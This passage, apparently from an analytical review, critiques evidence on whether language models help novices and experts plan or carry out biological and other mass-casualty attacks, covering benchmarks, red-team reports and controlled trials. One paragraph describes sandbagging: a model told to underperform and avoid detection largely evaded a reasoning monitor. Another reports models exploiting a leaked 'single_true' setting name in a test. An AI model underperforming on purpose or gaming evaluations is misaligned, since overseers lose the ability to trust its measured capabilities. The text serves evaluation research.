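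The wording of the questions probably makes models look more useful than they are. Experts wrote the VCT, so each question already contains the relevant observations in the right vocabulary, along with a short list of possible answers. Someone working alone has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter and describe them. One participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues, working on a programming task without an LLM, watched a whole video course to understand a standard tool that the question didn't explain. A benchmark can't measure how a model would respond to that person's first, muddled description of the problem.

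*Contamination* also inflates scores. It occurs when a model has seen the questions or answers during training and can recall the answers instead of working them out. Public benchmarks such as LAB-Bench are more exposed to this than private ones. OpenAI therefore used unpublished procedures for TroubleshootingBench, which makes its 156 questions better evidence than 156 public ones would be. Private tests can still reveal answers in other ways. In a protein-design test that OpenAI has since retired, a model had to pick the working designs from sets of five without being told how many worked. Some interim versions of the model inferred that exactly one did, because the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true".

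Refusals mostly have the opposite effect. If a model knows the answer but declines to give it, counting the refusal as wrong understates what it knows. For its upper estimate, OpenAI counts refusals as right, which makes a more cautious model look more capable. On the 60-question test of tacit knowledge, Astra scores 63% if refusals count as wrong, well below the experts, and 90% if they count as right, well above them. The difference is 16 questions.

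SecureBio leaves out the refused questions and scores the rest. That is reasonable when refusals are rare, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), which covers pathogens of particular concern for misuse. Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it did answer, but those may well have been easier. A model can also give part of the answer after refusing. SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 decline a task and then offer an "alternative" that partly solved it.

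A low score may also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. *Capability elicitation* means getting a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, because better prompts, longer runs or additional training might reveal more ability. Outsiders often find it difficult to judge how hard a developer tried. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with the STREAM reporting standard. The report on OpenAI's o3 model fully or partly met only 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its ProtocolQA test.

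A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, software that monitored its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures. This shows that the model can hide its ability when told to, but not that it does so unprompted. Still, OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to hide its ability. Sandbagging matters little for the VCT, where Astra already beats the experts, but it matters more for the Critical tests, where a low score is the reason for not imposing stricter safeguards.

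None of these tests requires physical work, and people disagree about how much that matters. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments can be falsely reassuring if they treat tacit knowledge as a strong barrier or use poor benchmarks. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and argue that LLMs can put into words much of what such projects require. His success shows that determined people sometimes manage without the usual training, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and his work was in chemistry, not biology. But in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, LLMs didn't significantly raise completion rates.

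### Novices with and without chatbots

Zhang and colleagues, who worked mainly at the AI company Scale AI and at SecureBio, gave 57 novices benchmark tasks from eight sets, including the VCT, the HPCT, LAB-Bench and two sets of long programming and design tasks. Participants had up to 90 minutes for each VCT question and up to 13 hours for the longest exercise. Those with AI could choose among several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

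According to the abstract, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy was about 5% without LLMs and just over 17% with them, a relative uplift of about 3.4 and an absolute uplift of about 12 percentage points. The effect is large by any of these measures, though novices with LLMs were still wrong more than four times out of five.

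On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, more than five times as high, but the all-or-nothing scoring makes this ratio look more dramatic than the underlying change. If every question had seven statements and the errors were independent, those scores would correspond to judging about 65% and 83% of individual statements correctly, a ratio of only 1.3. Both ratios are valid, and which is more relevant depends on whether a single misjudgement would ruin the real task. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many selections each participant would have had to change to reach the right answer, and the LLM users would have needed fewer changes.

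Two separate groups produced these results. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. These questions made up six of the eight task sets, including the VCT. Another 47 people, who could program in Python and had science or engineering backgrounds, did the long tasks, usually one each. Hundreds of answers to the written and multiple-choice questions can show fairly precisely how those ten people performed, but not how much novices in general vary.

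Not all the participants were complete beginners. One who answered a LAB-Bench question without AI mentioned drawing on "past wet lab work", and some had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them. Previous experience with language models could have increased the measured uplift, while laboratory experience could have reduced it by helping people who worked without AI.

The 47 programmers were randomly assigned to work with or without LLMs. The ten others alternated, doing one task with LLMs and the next without. Alternating largely cancels out differences in ability, because each person serves as their own comparison. But the participants always knew which condition came next. Someone might learn a concept from a chatbot in one task and use it unaided in the next, which would shrink the measured difference. Or they might try less hard on the tasks where they had lost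 a tool they had come to rely on, which would enlarge it. In several notes from the unaided tasks, participants dwelt on how much easier an LLM would have made the work. They were paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers, so nobody had a strong reason to persist.

Novices with LLMs outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. They scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2% on the VCT and 41.3% to 31.0% on the HPCT, but the experts led 32.5% to 25.3% on SecureBio's test of general molecular biology. The comparison favors the novices, who had LLMs and up to an hour and a half per question on these three tests, while the experts had no LLM and at most half an hour. The scores of novices without AI barely changed with more time, but experts might have used it better. The results show that a novice with a chatbot can outscore a specialist who has less time and no chatbot.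 The study didn't test experts with chatbots, who might be the more worrying attackers.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score, and on LAB-Bench they scored 60.5% to the novices' 42.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people used the models badly. Most participants checked the models' answers, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe, but those who deferred more tended to score higher, so a novice's own judgement could make the result worse in these tests.

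The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. Novices with LLMs got 27.8% right, while the best model alone got 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. But this comparison used only 18 questions, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early because some participants found questions from the exam posted in full online. That exposure is at least as plausible an explanation for the novices' higher score.

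Long-Form Virology, a 13-hour exercise with six connected design problems, may have produced the most revealing result, because AI didn't help. Participants without LLMs scored 58.2% and those with LLMs scored 53.4%, which was not a significant difference. Both groups had received the key scientific paper and two hours to read it. Zhang and colleagues think this left an LLM much less to contribute, since participants only had to read the right source instead of searching for it.

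If this explanation is right, part of the uplift on other tasks came from help with finding and selecting information, and someone who already has the right document would gain much less. The size of the uplift would then depend on whether the attacker in the threat model can find that document alone. But the exercise is weak evidence for this explanation. Only about fifteen people took part, the LLM group did better on one of the six problems and worse on three, and the instructions for the last problem accidentally left out a required part. The exercise could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI.

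Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger a refusal, with Long-Form Virology the only real exception. But the HPCT is another exception, since it concerns pathogens chosen for their potential for misuse, and Claude Opus 4 refused nearly all of it in SecureBio's tests. Still, participants could switch to a model that refused less, and the figure comes from free-text notes in which nobody had to mention refusals. The percentages also don't fit any total of 57 people or fewer, but they do fit a total of 77, so the researchers probably counted some participants more than once.

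LLMs made the novices more confident as well as more accurate. Both groups overestimated how often they were right, though the group with LLMs did so somewhat less. When participants with LLMs reported being 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without. Someone that sure of a wrong answer only loses points on a benchmark, but might spend weeks acting on it in a laboratory.

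## Red-team and attack-planning exercises

In a red-team exercise, people decide what to ask the model instead of working through a benchmark's preset questions. AI companies often hire outside experts to do this before they release a model.

### Experts probing a model

In April 2026 the New York Times published accounts from a small group of biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies. According to a summary by SFist, a San Francisco news site, several chatbots gave them detailed answers about obtaining genetic material, modifying pathogens and releasing them in public places. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, told the newspaper that one chatbot added steps to an attack plan without being asked, "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it." La Nación's *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, a Spanish version of the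 report, states that the experts shared more than a dozen conversations.

One such conversation is enough to show that a model can produce dangerous-looking text. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm. We can't tell from the conversations whether that is true, because nobody gave a similar expert the same task with only a search engine. Nor is it enough that the information is public, since it can still be hard to find, select and combine. Zhang and colleagues suspect that help with this produced part of the uplift they measured.

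Relman's remark suggests a kind of help that search engines rarely give, because they mostly return what the user thought to look for. But Relman is a specialist who can steer a conversation and understand the answers. In La Tercera's *Qué se sabe de los bots de IA*, the virologist Gustavo Palacios doubts that people without technical knowledge would get far, and compares the work to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together. Jens Kuhn, a biological weapons expert quoted in the same article, thinks that turning a virus into a weapon is the harder problem and that AI could help with the logistics.

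Outsiders can check very little of this. A confidentiality agreement prevents Relman from naming the chatbot, and he asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen. The experts also chose which conversations to share, so readers can't tell how often the same models refused or made mistakes.

Testers' impressions differ too. Lauren Kahn, who studies the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI. She found the step-by-step detail of its answers "a little bit novel" but not alarming, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). Relman was more worried, perhaps because chatbots improved enormously between her test and his. But the two also have different specialities and asked different questions.

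Probing is still a good way to find weaknesses in a model's safeguards, because a single dangerous answer shows that the safeguards don't always hold. Finding none is much weaker evidence that they do, since a more persistent tester might get one.

### RAND's twelve teams

Planning trials add the missing comparison group. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND report published in January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had twelve teams of three researchers play attackers in four scenarios. The attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of two unnamed LLMs, "A" or "B". Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per member. RAND wanted each team to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience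 of LLMs, so the participants were not novices.

Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They graded alone, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then graded again. The researchers combined each plan's biological and operational scores into a geometric mean, which penalises plans that are much weaker on one score than the other. For example, a plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, compared with 3 for a plan that scores 3 on both.

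Plans from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and those from the LLM teams averaged 3.30. The difference of −0.22 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If LLMs made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. No plan came close to 7, where the "satisfactory" range begins.

Twelve plans are too few to support Mouton and colleagues' firm conclusion that planning a biological attack was beyond what the LLMs of summer 2023 could help with. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the study could easily have missed a benefit of half a point. Mouton and colleagues say they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would have taken ten times as many teams. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also objects that a study of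 planning can't show whether LLMs increase the risk of an attack.

The trial tested LLMs together with their safeguards, and a version without safeguards might have helped more. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users mostly went back to Google. LLM B answered more freely, but its users spent time checking its answers, and one team thought it had "maybe slowed us down".

Three extra teams, all with an LLM, worked on one of the four scenarios. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was highly skilled with LLMs but had no background in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams. This is weak evidence that skilled users get far more out of a model, because, judging by the logs, the team seems to have owed its score mainly to careful reading of academic papers. The team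 also started late, and its four graders skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues conclude that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had an LLM.

The researchers also searched the chat logs for troubling answers and found several, including a discussion of which pathogens could cause mass casualties. Most of the content matched public sources, such as the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If a newspaper had printed these exchanges, they would probably have looked much like the ones that alarmed readers in 2026, but the teams with LLMs didn't write better plans than the teams without them.

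### OpenAI's trial and the argument over its statistics

At the end of the same month, OpenAI released the results of a trial with more participants and much shorter tasks, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The participants were 50 experts with biology doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent so that nobody would learn a complete process. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the trial couldn't test whether anyone could put together a coherent plan.

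Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10. On average, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Neither group worked faster with it.

The apparently larger benefit to experts could come from differences in the model's refusals as well as in the users' knowledge, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version, and some of them spent considerable time trying to get around its safeguards.

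The scoring also exaggerated some differences. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, even if they had those right. Walsh objects that they scored about the same as people who had found nothing. The rule has some logic, since a failed early step does stop an attack. But a real attacker might notice the gap and fill it, and the rest of the answer would then be useful.

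OpenAI reported that none of the gains was statistically significant. It compared the groups separately on each task and measure, and applied a *Bonferroni correction*, which sets a stricter threshold for significance as the number of comparisons grows. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested only that and made no correction.

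Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, called the correction inappropriate. He argued that it is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether an LLM makes people more accurate. He also pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, which would happen one time in 32 if each task were a coin toss. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it.

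Marcus is right that the main question called for a single test of total accuracy. That test is convincing if the researchers commit to it in advance, but choosing it after seeing the data brings back the problem that the correction is meant to solve. His other evidence is weaker. The same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent. If chance put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on every task. He also cites the split of four high scorers to one, but if five high scorers were randomly divided between two groups of 25, at least four would land in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

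Whichever test is right, GPT-4 probably helped the experts a little. OpenAI said that nobody knew how large a gain would be dangerous, and that missing a real effect could be much worse than raising a false alarm. That is a good reason not to treat a statistically insignificant result as showing that the model is safe. The researchers also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than they had expected, which leaves less for an LLM to add.

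### Larger gains in Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has run several trials. In 2024 it tested Claude 3 with 30 experts in three groups and found no significant uplift, according to Gupta and colleagues' comparison of studies. In 2025 it reported that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without a model, and participants with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. But each group had only eight to ten people, and Anthropic reported the ratios without a significance test. With so few people, two or three unusually able participants could account for much of the gap between the two models.

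Anthropic also studied biologists with doctorates. It reported in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card that those with the model scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, experts with the model earned significantly more of the available points than experts with only the internet (64% versus 37%). Even the best plans were not fully viable.

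Mythos Preview's ratio, about 1.7, is lower than Opus 4's, but the newer model may help at least as much. People who score 37% without a model can improve at most 2.7-fold. The participants and tasks also changed between trials, so the ratios can't show a trend. But they show that people with advanced training can do much better on planning tasks with a model's help. Amazon's study, the largest planning trial so far, left such people out.

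### Writing a plan and revising one

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited people with limited scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They excluded experts, reasoning that experts can plan such attacks without AI. Anthropic's results make this reasoning doubtful, because people who can already do something may still do it much better with help.

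The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and over 500 took part, each working alone. Every participant received a scenario with a fixed weapon, target and budget, and a one-page profile of the attacker to play. In three domains the attacker was a lone man with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear domain he was a smuggler with $75,000, and the goal was to obtain material for a weapon and take it across a border, not to build or use one.

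On the first day, participants had six hours to write a plan. The "treatment" group used the AI model, which the organisers gave a false name so that nobody would recognise it. The other two groups used an ordinary search engine. One of them, the "crossover" group, returned for a second day and had four hours to revise their plans with the model.

This design separates two effects. *Generative uplift* is how much AI improves plans that people write from scratch. The researchers measured it by comparing the treatment group's plans with all the first-day plans written without AI. *Revisionist uplift* is how much people improve an existing plan by revising it with AI. The researchers measured it by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with the same group's first-day plans.

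The measure of revisionist uplift has a serious flaw. The crossover group got both the model and four more hours, and no group revised its plans without AI. People often improve a draft just by returning to it the next day, so some of the measured uplift may come from the extra time. A fourth group revising with only a search engine would have separated the two effects.

The comparison for generative uplift is fairer, since both groups had the same six hours. But Gupta and colleagues write that people without the model had internet search "instead", so it is unclear whether the treatment group could search the web too. If it couldn't, the study compared an LLM with the internet, whereas the RAND and OpenAI trials compared the internet plus an LLM with the internet alone. Real attackers would have both, so in that case the study could understate the uplift.

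At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or organised crime graded each plan, without knowing whether its author had used AI. The technical experts rated the accuracy and completeness of each step on 11-point scales and estimated its chance of success as a percentage. They rated each step as if the earlier ones had succeeded, which gives the kind of estimate used in attack-chain models. Both panels also estimated the chance that the whole plan would deliver the weapon and cause mass casualties.

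### The decision rule and its one positive result

Gupta and colleagues set their criteria for "material uplift" in advance. At least one of the many ratings had to improve by a statistically significant amount after a Bonferroni correction, and by at least 10% of the scale (10 percentage points for an estimated chance of success). Both conditions had to hold for generative and revisionist uplift alike.

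The correction is easier to defend here than in OpenAI's trial, because a rule that counts an improvement in any of dozens of ratings would otherwise produce many false alarms. The minimum size is also useful, though 10% is arbitrary, because it defines how large a gain must be to count as material, which OpenAI left open. On a scale from 1 to 10, the minimum is 0.9, so OpenAI's gain of 0.88 for experts would have just missed it. The RAND study was too small to reliably detect the smallest gain that Amazon would call material.

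Requiring both generative and revisionist uplift is harder to justify. A model that greatly helped people write plans from scratch but didn't help them revise plans they had drafted without it would pass as harmless, even though an attacker could use it to write the first draft. This could happen in practice, since Gupta and colleagues found significant generative and revisionist effects in opposite directions in at least one domain.

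The researchers had three other criteria, including expert-level instruction and reliability. They considered expert-level instruction present if graders rated at least 10% of the sampled material as good as the teaching of an experienced specialist with a doctorate. For reliability, they compared the estimated chances of success with the record of past plots. The table shows the results, with the reliability threshold in brackets.

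| Domain | Material uplift | Rated expert-level | Chance of delivery | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

The chances come from whichever panel was more pessimistic on average, and for the nuclear scenario "delivery" means obtaining and smuggling the material.

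Graders rated almost exactly the same share of the material as expert-level in the radiological and chemical domains, but only the radiological domain met the rule for material uplift. A model can therefore explain things as well as a specialist without improving the user's plan by the required amount, so the experts' conversations with chatbots provide little evidence about uplift. In the chemical domain, the model helped people revise the operational parts of their plans but not the science.

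The remaining criterion, that the model had to give scientific instructions, hardly tests anything. Software searched each conversation for a word such as "steps" and a scientific term such as "gram", so a bread recipe could pass. In every domain, between 96% and 98% of cases passed.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the radiological result. The rule requires both generative and revisionist uplift, but Gupta and colleagues mention only generative uplift when they discuss the result, and their top recommendation is to find out where that uplift came from. The technical experts gave radiological plans written with AI from the start an average 28% chance of delivery, compared with 17% for plans that people first wrote alone and then revised with AI, perhaps because people who already had a plan stuck to its weak ideas. In a summary table, the researchers describe the radiological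 uplift as only "slightly above" the threshold.

The bars for reliability are odd because the easiest test goes to a type of weapon that plotters have rarely managed to use. Someone used a chemical agent in 214 of 387 recorded plots, so the bar for chemical weapons is 55%. Only three of 42 radiological plots got that far, so the bar for radiological weapons is 7%. If the two bars were swapped, the radiological plans, at 23%, would have failed and the chemical plans, at 11%, would have passed. One more success among the 42 radiological plots would have raised that bar to almost 10%. The criterion also considers only plans made with AI, so it doesn't measure how much the AI contributed.

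### The retest and the researchers' position

After the trial, Amazon trained the model on examples meant to counter the radiological uplift and updated the system that filters its answers. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested with the same framework. They don't give the number of participants or the scores for the retest, so readers can't tell whether the uplift disappeared or fell just below the thresholds.

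The radiological score was likely to fall somewhat even without the new safeguards. It was the highest of the four domain scores and only slightly above the threshold, so chance probably contributed to it, and a repeat would tend to come out lower. The researchers would have had to retest the original model alongside the modified one to separate the effect of the safeguards from chance.

Most of the researchers were also testing their own employer's product. Walsh had warned in 2024 that studies funded by AI companies would raise suspicions about conflicts of interest, but that outside researchers might not get access to unreleased models. Amazon published an unwelcome result for one domain, which counts in its favour, but the reassuring retest depends entirely on the company's word.

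The paper's counts don't all agree. It reports 527 participants, but its table of group sizes adds up to 531, a difference too small to have much effect on the results. It also reports 67 graders in one place and 78 in another (46 technical and 32 operational experts). The higher figure probably counts some people twice, because the radiological and nuclear domains list eleven technical experts each, and the paper notes that these were largely the same people. Counting them once gives 67.

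### What graders can and cannot judge

In all of these trials, graders estimated the plans' feasibility by reading them, without testing whether they would work. Nobody can check the estimates for the dangerous parts. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is unavoidable because nobody is allowed to carry out the plans.

The estimates seem rough. Amazon asked both panels how likely each plan was to cause mass casualties. For the biological plans made with AI, the technical experts' answers averaged 2.6% and the operational experts' averaged 19.6%. Amazon used the lower figure, which kept the biological domain below its 4% bar. The average of the two, about 11%, would have been above that bar, though the domain would still have fallen short of the bar for delivery.

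The technical experts also gave the chemical plans an 11% chance of delivering the weapon and an 11% chance of causing mass casualties, which implies that almost any successful release would harm at least 100 people. In the records the researchers used to set their thresholds, only 11 of the 214 chemical plots in which someone used an agent (about 5%) caused that many casualties. Many of those plotters may have had smaller aims than the attackers in Amazon's scenario, who targeted a large public event. Even so, the experts seem to have paid little attention to how often a release goes wrong, as Aum Shinrikyo's did in Tokyo.

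If graders are equally optimistic about all plans, a comparison between groups can still be fair. A bias towards the way LLMs write would be worse, because it would favour the group with LLMs. OpenAI noticed that participants with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details, and suggested that people who search the web may not write down everything they find. Amazon's organisers removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" from the plans and told graders not to penalise short bullet points. But they couldn't remove every trace of an LLM's style, and a plan that looks thorough may get a better score than it deserves.

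Planning exercises also miss the help a model could give after the plan is written. Someone who tries to carry out a plan runs into unforeseen problems and can ask the model about each one, for weeks if necessary. The model's advice might fix a plan that graders considered hopeless, or it might lead the person further in the wrong direction. A planning trial can't detect either effect because it ends when participants hand in their plans.

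## Trials in a working laboratory

A plan that graders rate highly can still fail in the laboratory, where someone has to keep cells alive, measure tiny volumes of liquid and work out why nothing has grown. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI concluded that existing evaluations arguably missed these physical obstacles, and that answering the sceptics would probably require studies of people doing physical work. Few such studies are public. One had 153 participants, and the others were very small or short.

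### Harmless stand-ins

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they choose a harmless task that calls for similar skills. Romero-Severson and colleagues had participants insert a gene into laboratory bacteria, which then produced proinsulin, the substance the body turns into insulin. Hong and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit research group Active Site, used an adeno-associated virus (AAV), which can't multiply on its own.

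Making AAV involves some of the same techniques as making a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence, so someone who can't make AAV would probably fail at the dangerous virus too. But Active Site describes AAV as generally simpler to build than influenza, so the share of novices who succeed probably overstates how many could make something harmful. The uplift from a chatbot could be larger or smaller for a harder virus, depending on whether the chatbot can help with the extra difficulties.

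According to Romero-Severson and colleagues, a good stand-in task is safe, represents what the attacker in the threat model would do, and is so hard that almost nobody completes it without AI. People should also be able to attempt each part even if they failed the one before, and the result shouldn't depend on an observer's opinion.

Researchers can't be sure that a task is the right difficulty until people have tried it. A trial reveals little if most people succeed without AI, which leaves a model little room to help, or if nearly everyone fails even with AI. The tasks in the two pilots described next turned out to be rather easy, and the main measure in the larger trial was too hard.

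### Two small pilots

In 2024, Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign of uplift, but everyone did "surprisingly well". Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than many believe. That is reasonable for basic procedures, but a trial can't show much uplift if people do the task well without AI.

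None of the ten employees in the Los Alamos pilot had laboratory experience. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT completed the three-day procedure, compared with one without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance alone would give its users a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time.

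The lead also shrank when people could try again. After two attempts, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished, and laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three of the four and two of the three. This fits the earlier point that retrying can replace some of the help a model gives. But specialists also gave hints to participants who got stuck, so both groups probably looked more capable than they were.

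Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should record in detail how people use AI and where they go wrong, rather than aim for statistical significance. While preparing the pilot, they tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and it repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Observations like this show how advice fails, which a success rate can't. But finding out whether AI helps more often than it hinders requires many more than ten people.

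### How the Active Site trial worked

For the larger trial, Hong and colleagues recruited people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all, from late June to late August 2025.

The trial had five tasks. Pipetting was a warm-up. The three "core" tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA into a small ring called a *plasmid*, and producing AAV. The last task was measuring the amount of a particular RNA in a sample. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, learn to use the machines, and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

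Everyone had four hours of training in how to use LLMs. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to the AI group. The groups were similar in most respects, though 15 people in the AI group already had a bachelor's or master's degree, compared with seven in the internet group. If this affected the results, it probably favoured the AI group slightly.

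The AI group could use the internet and any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including GPT-5 once it came out in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests and answers, so refusals are less likely to explain a weak effect than they were in RAND's planning trial. The organisers blocked LLMs for the internet group, but four people in it admitted to using one. Leaving them out didn't change any of the conclusions.

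Participants knew which group they were in, but the people assessing their work did not. Two couriers collected samples labelled with codes and mixed the two groups' samples together. The assessors then measured features such as the number of living cells or the sequence of a plasmid. These measurements don't depend on writing style, so they avoid a possible bias in planning trials, where graders might favour text that sounds like an LLM.

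Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began, and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. They later changed some criteria, including the threshold for virus production, which they lowered fivefold after the trial because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original one. They were still blind to the groups when they lowered it, so they couldn't have chosen the new threshold to favor either group.

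AI companies had an interest in the outcome. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the work, was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board. The funders commented on the design but didn't control it. Registration and blinding make it hard for a funder to influence the main result, but they don't stop it from influencing which questions a trial addresses.

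### Few finishers, but more progress with AI

The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Relative uplift | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
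| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.290 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, with a p-value of 0.059, but that is from a test only for a benefit from AI. A test that also allowed for AI making performance worse would give a p-value of about 0.10.

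Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was larger (79.7% of the AI group succeeded, against 62.5% of the internet group, p = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues didn't correct for testing several tasks, and this result wouldn't be statistically significant if they had. The AI group was also faster at cell culture, with half of its members succeeding after 31 days, compared with 45 days for the internet group. On balance, AI probably did help people to grow cells.

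The researchers also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, such as starting the task, requesting the right materials and producing a first plasmid. For 21 of the 22 steps, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group. In its own summary, Active Site counts 16 of 17 steps. In both counts, the only exception is the final step of DNA assembly.

The leads on 21 of the 22 steps shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence, because the steps depend on each other. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has usually passed the first four, so a group that gets more people started will tend to lead on the later steps too. The evidence is closer to four leads in four tasks than to 21 in 22, and even those four aren't independent, because the same people did all the tasks. The choice of steps also matters a little, since the 22 leave out the registered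 halfway mark for virus production, which ten people in each group reached.

The AI group made more progress than the internet group but had fewer finishers. The simplest explanation is chance, because only nine people finished across both groups. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so the finishers were those who managed both virus production and DNA assembly. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus, and four of them had also assembled the DNA. In the internet group, nine produced the virus, and five of them had also assembled the DNA. If one more of the 14 had assembled the DNA, the groups would have had the same number of finishers.

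The overlap also shows that the same people tended to succeed at different tasks. If success at DNA assembly had been unrelated to success at virus production, only about two people in each group would have managed both. As in the earlier attack-chain example, a few capable people passed several steps.

Chance may be only part of the explanation. Chatbots may help most at the start, when a beginner has to find an approach and decide what to ask for. In the DNA task, the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was about as likely to request the right ones. This head start wouldn't help more people finish if they then got stuck on a problem the model couldn't solve. But with more than eight weeks, some of those who had got further might have finished.

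### An analysis chosen after the fact

Because so few people finished, the trial was unlikely to detect an effect on the core sequence unless it was large. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. The model accounts for differences in people's ability and in the difficulty of the tasks, and assumes that AI's effect on each task varies around a shared average. Results from tasks with many successes can then inform the estimates for tasks with few.

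For a new, similar task, the model estimates a relative uplift of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If its assumptions are right, AI has about an 86% chance of helping at all, and an uplift above 2.62 is unlikely.

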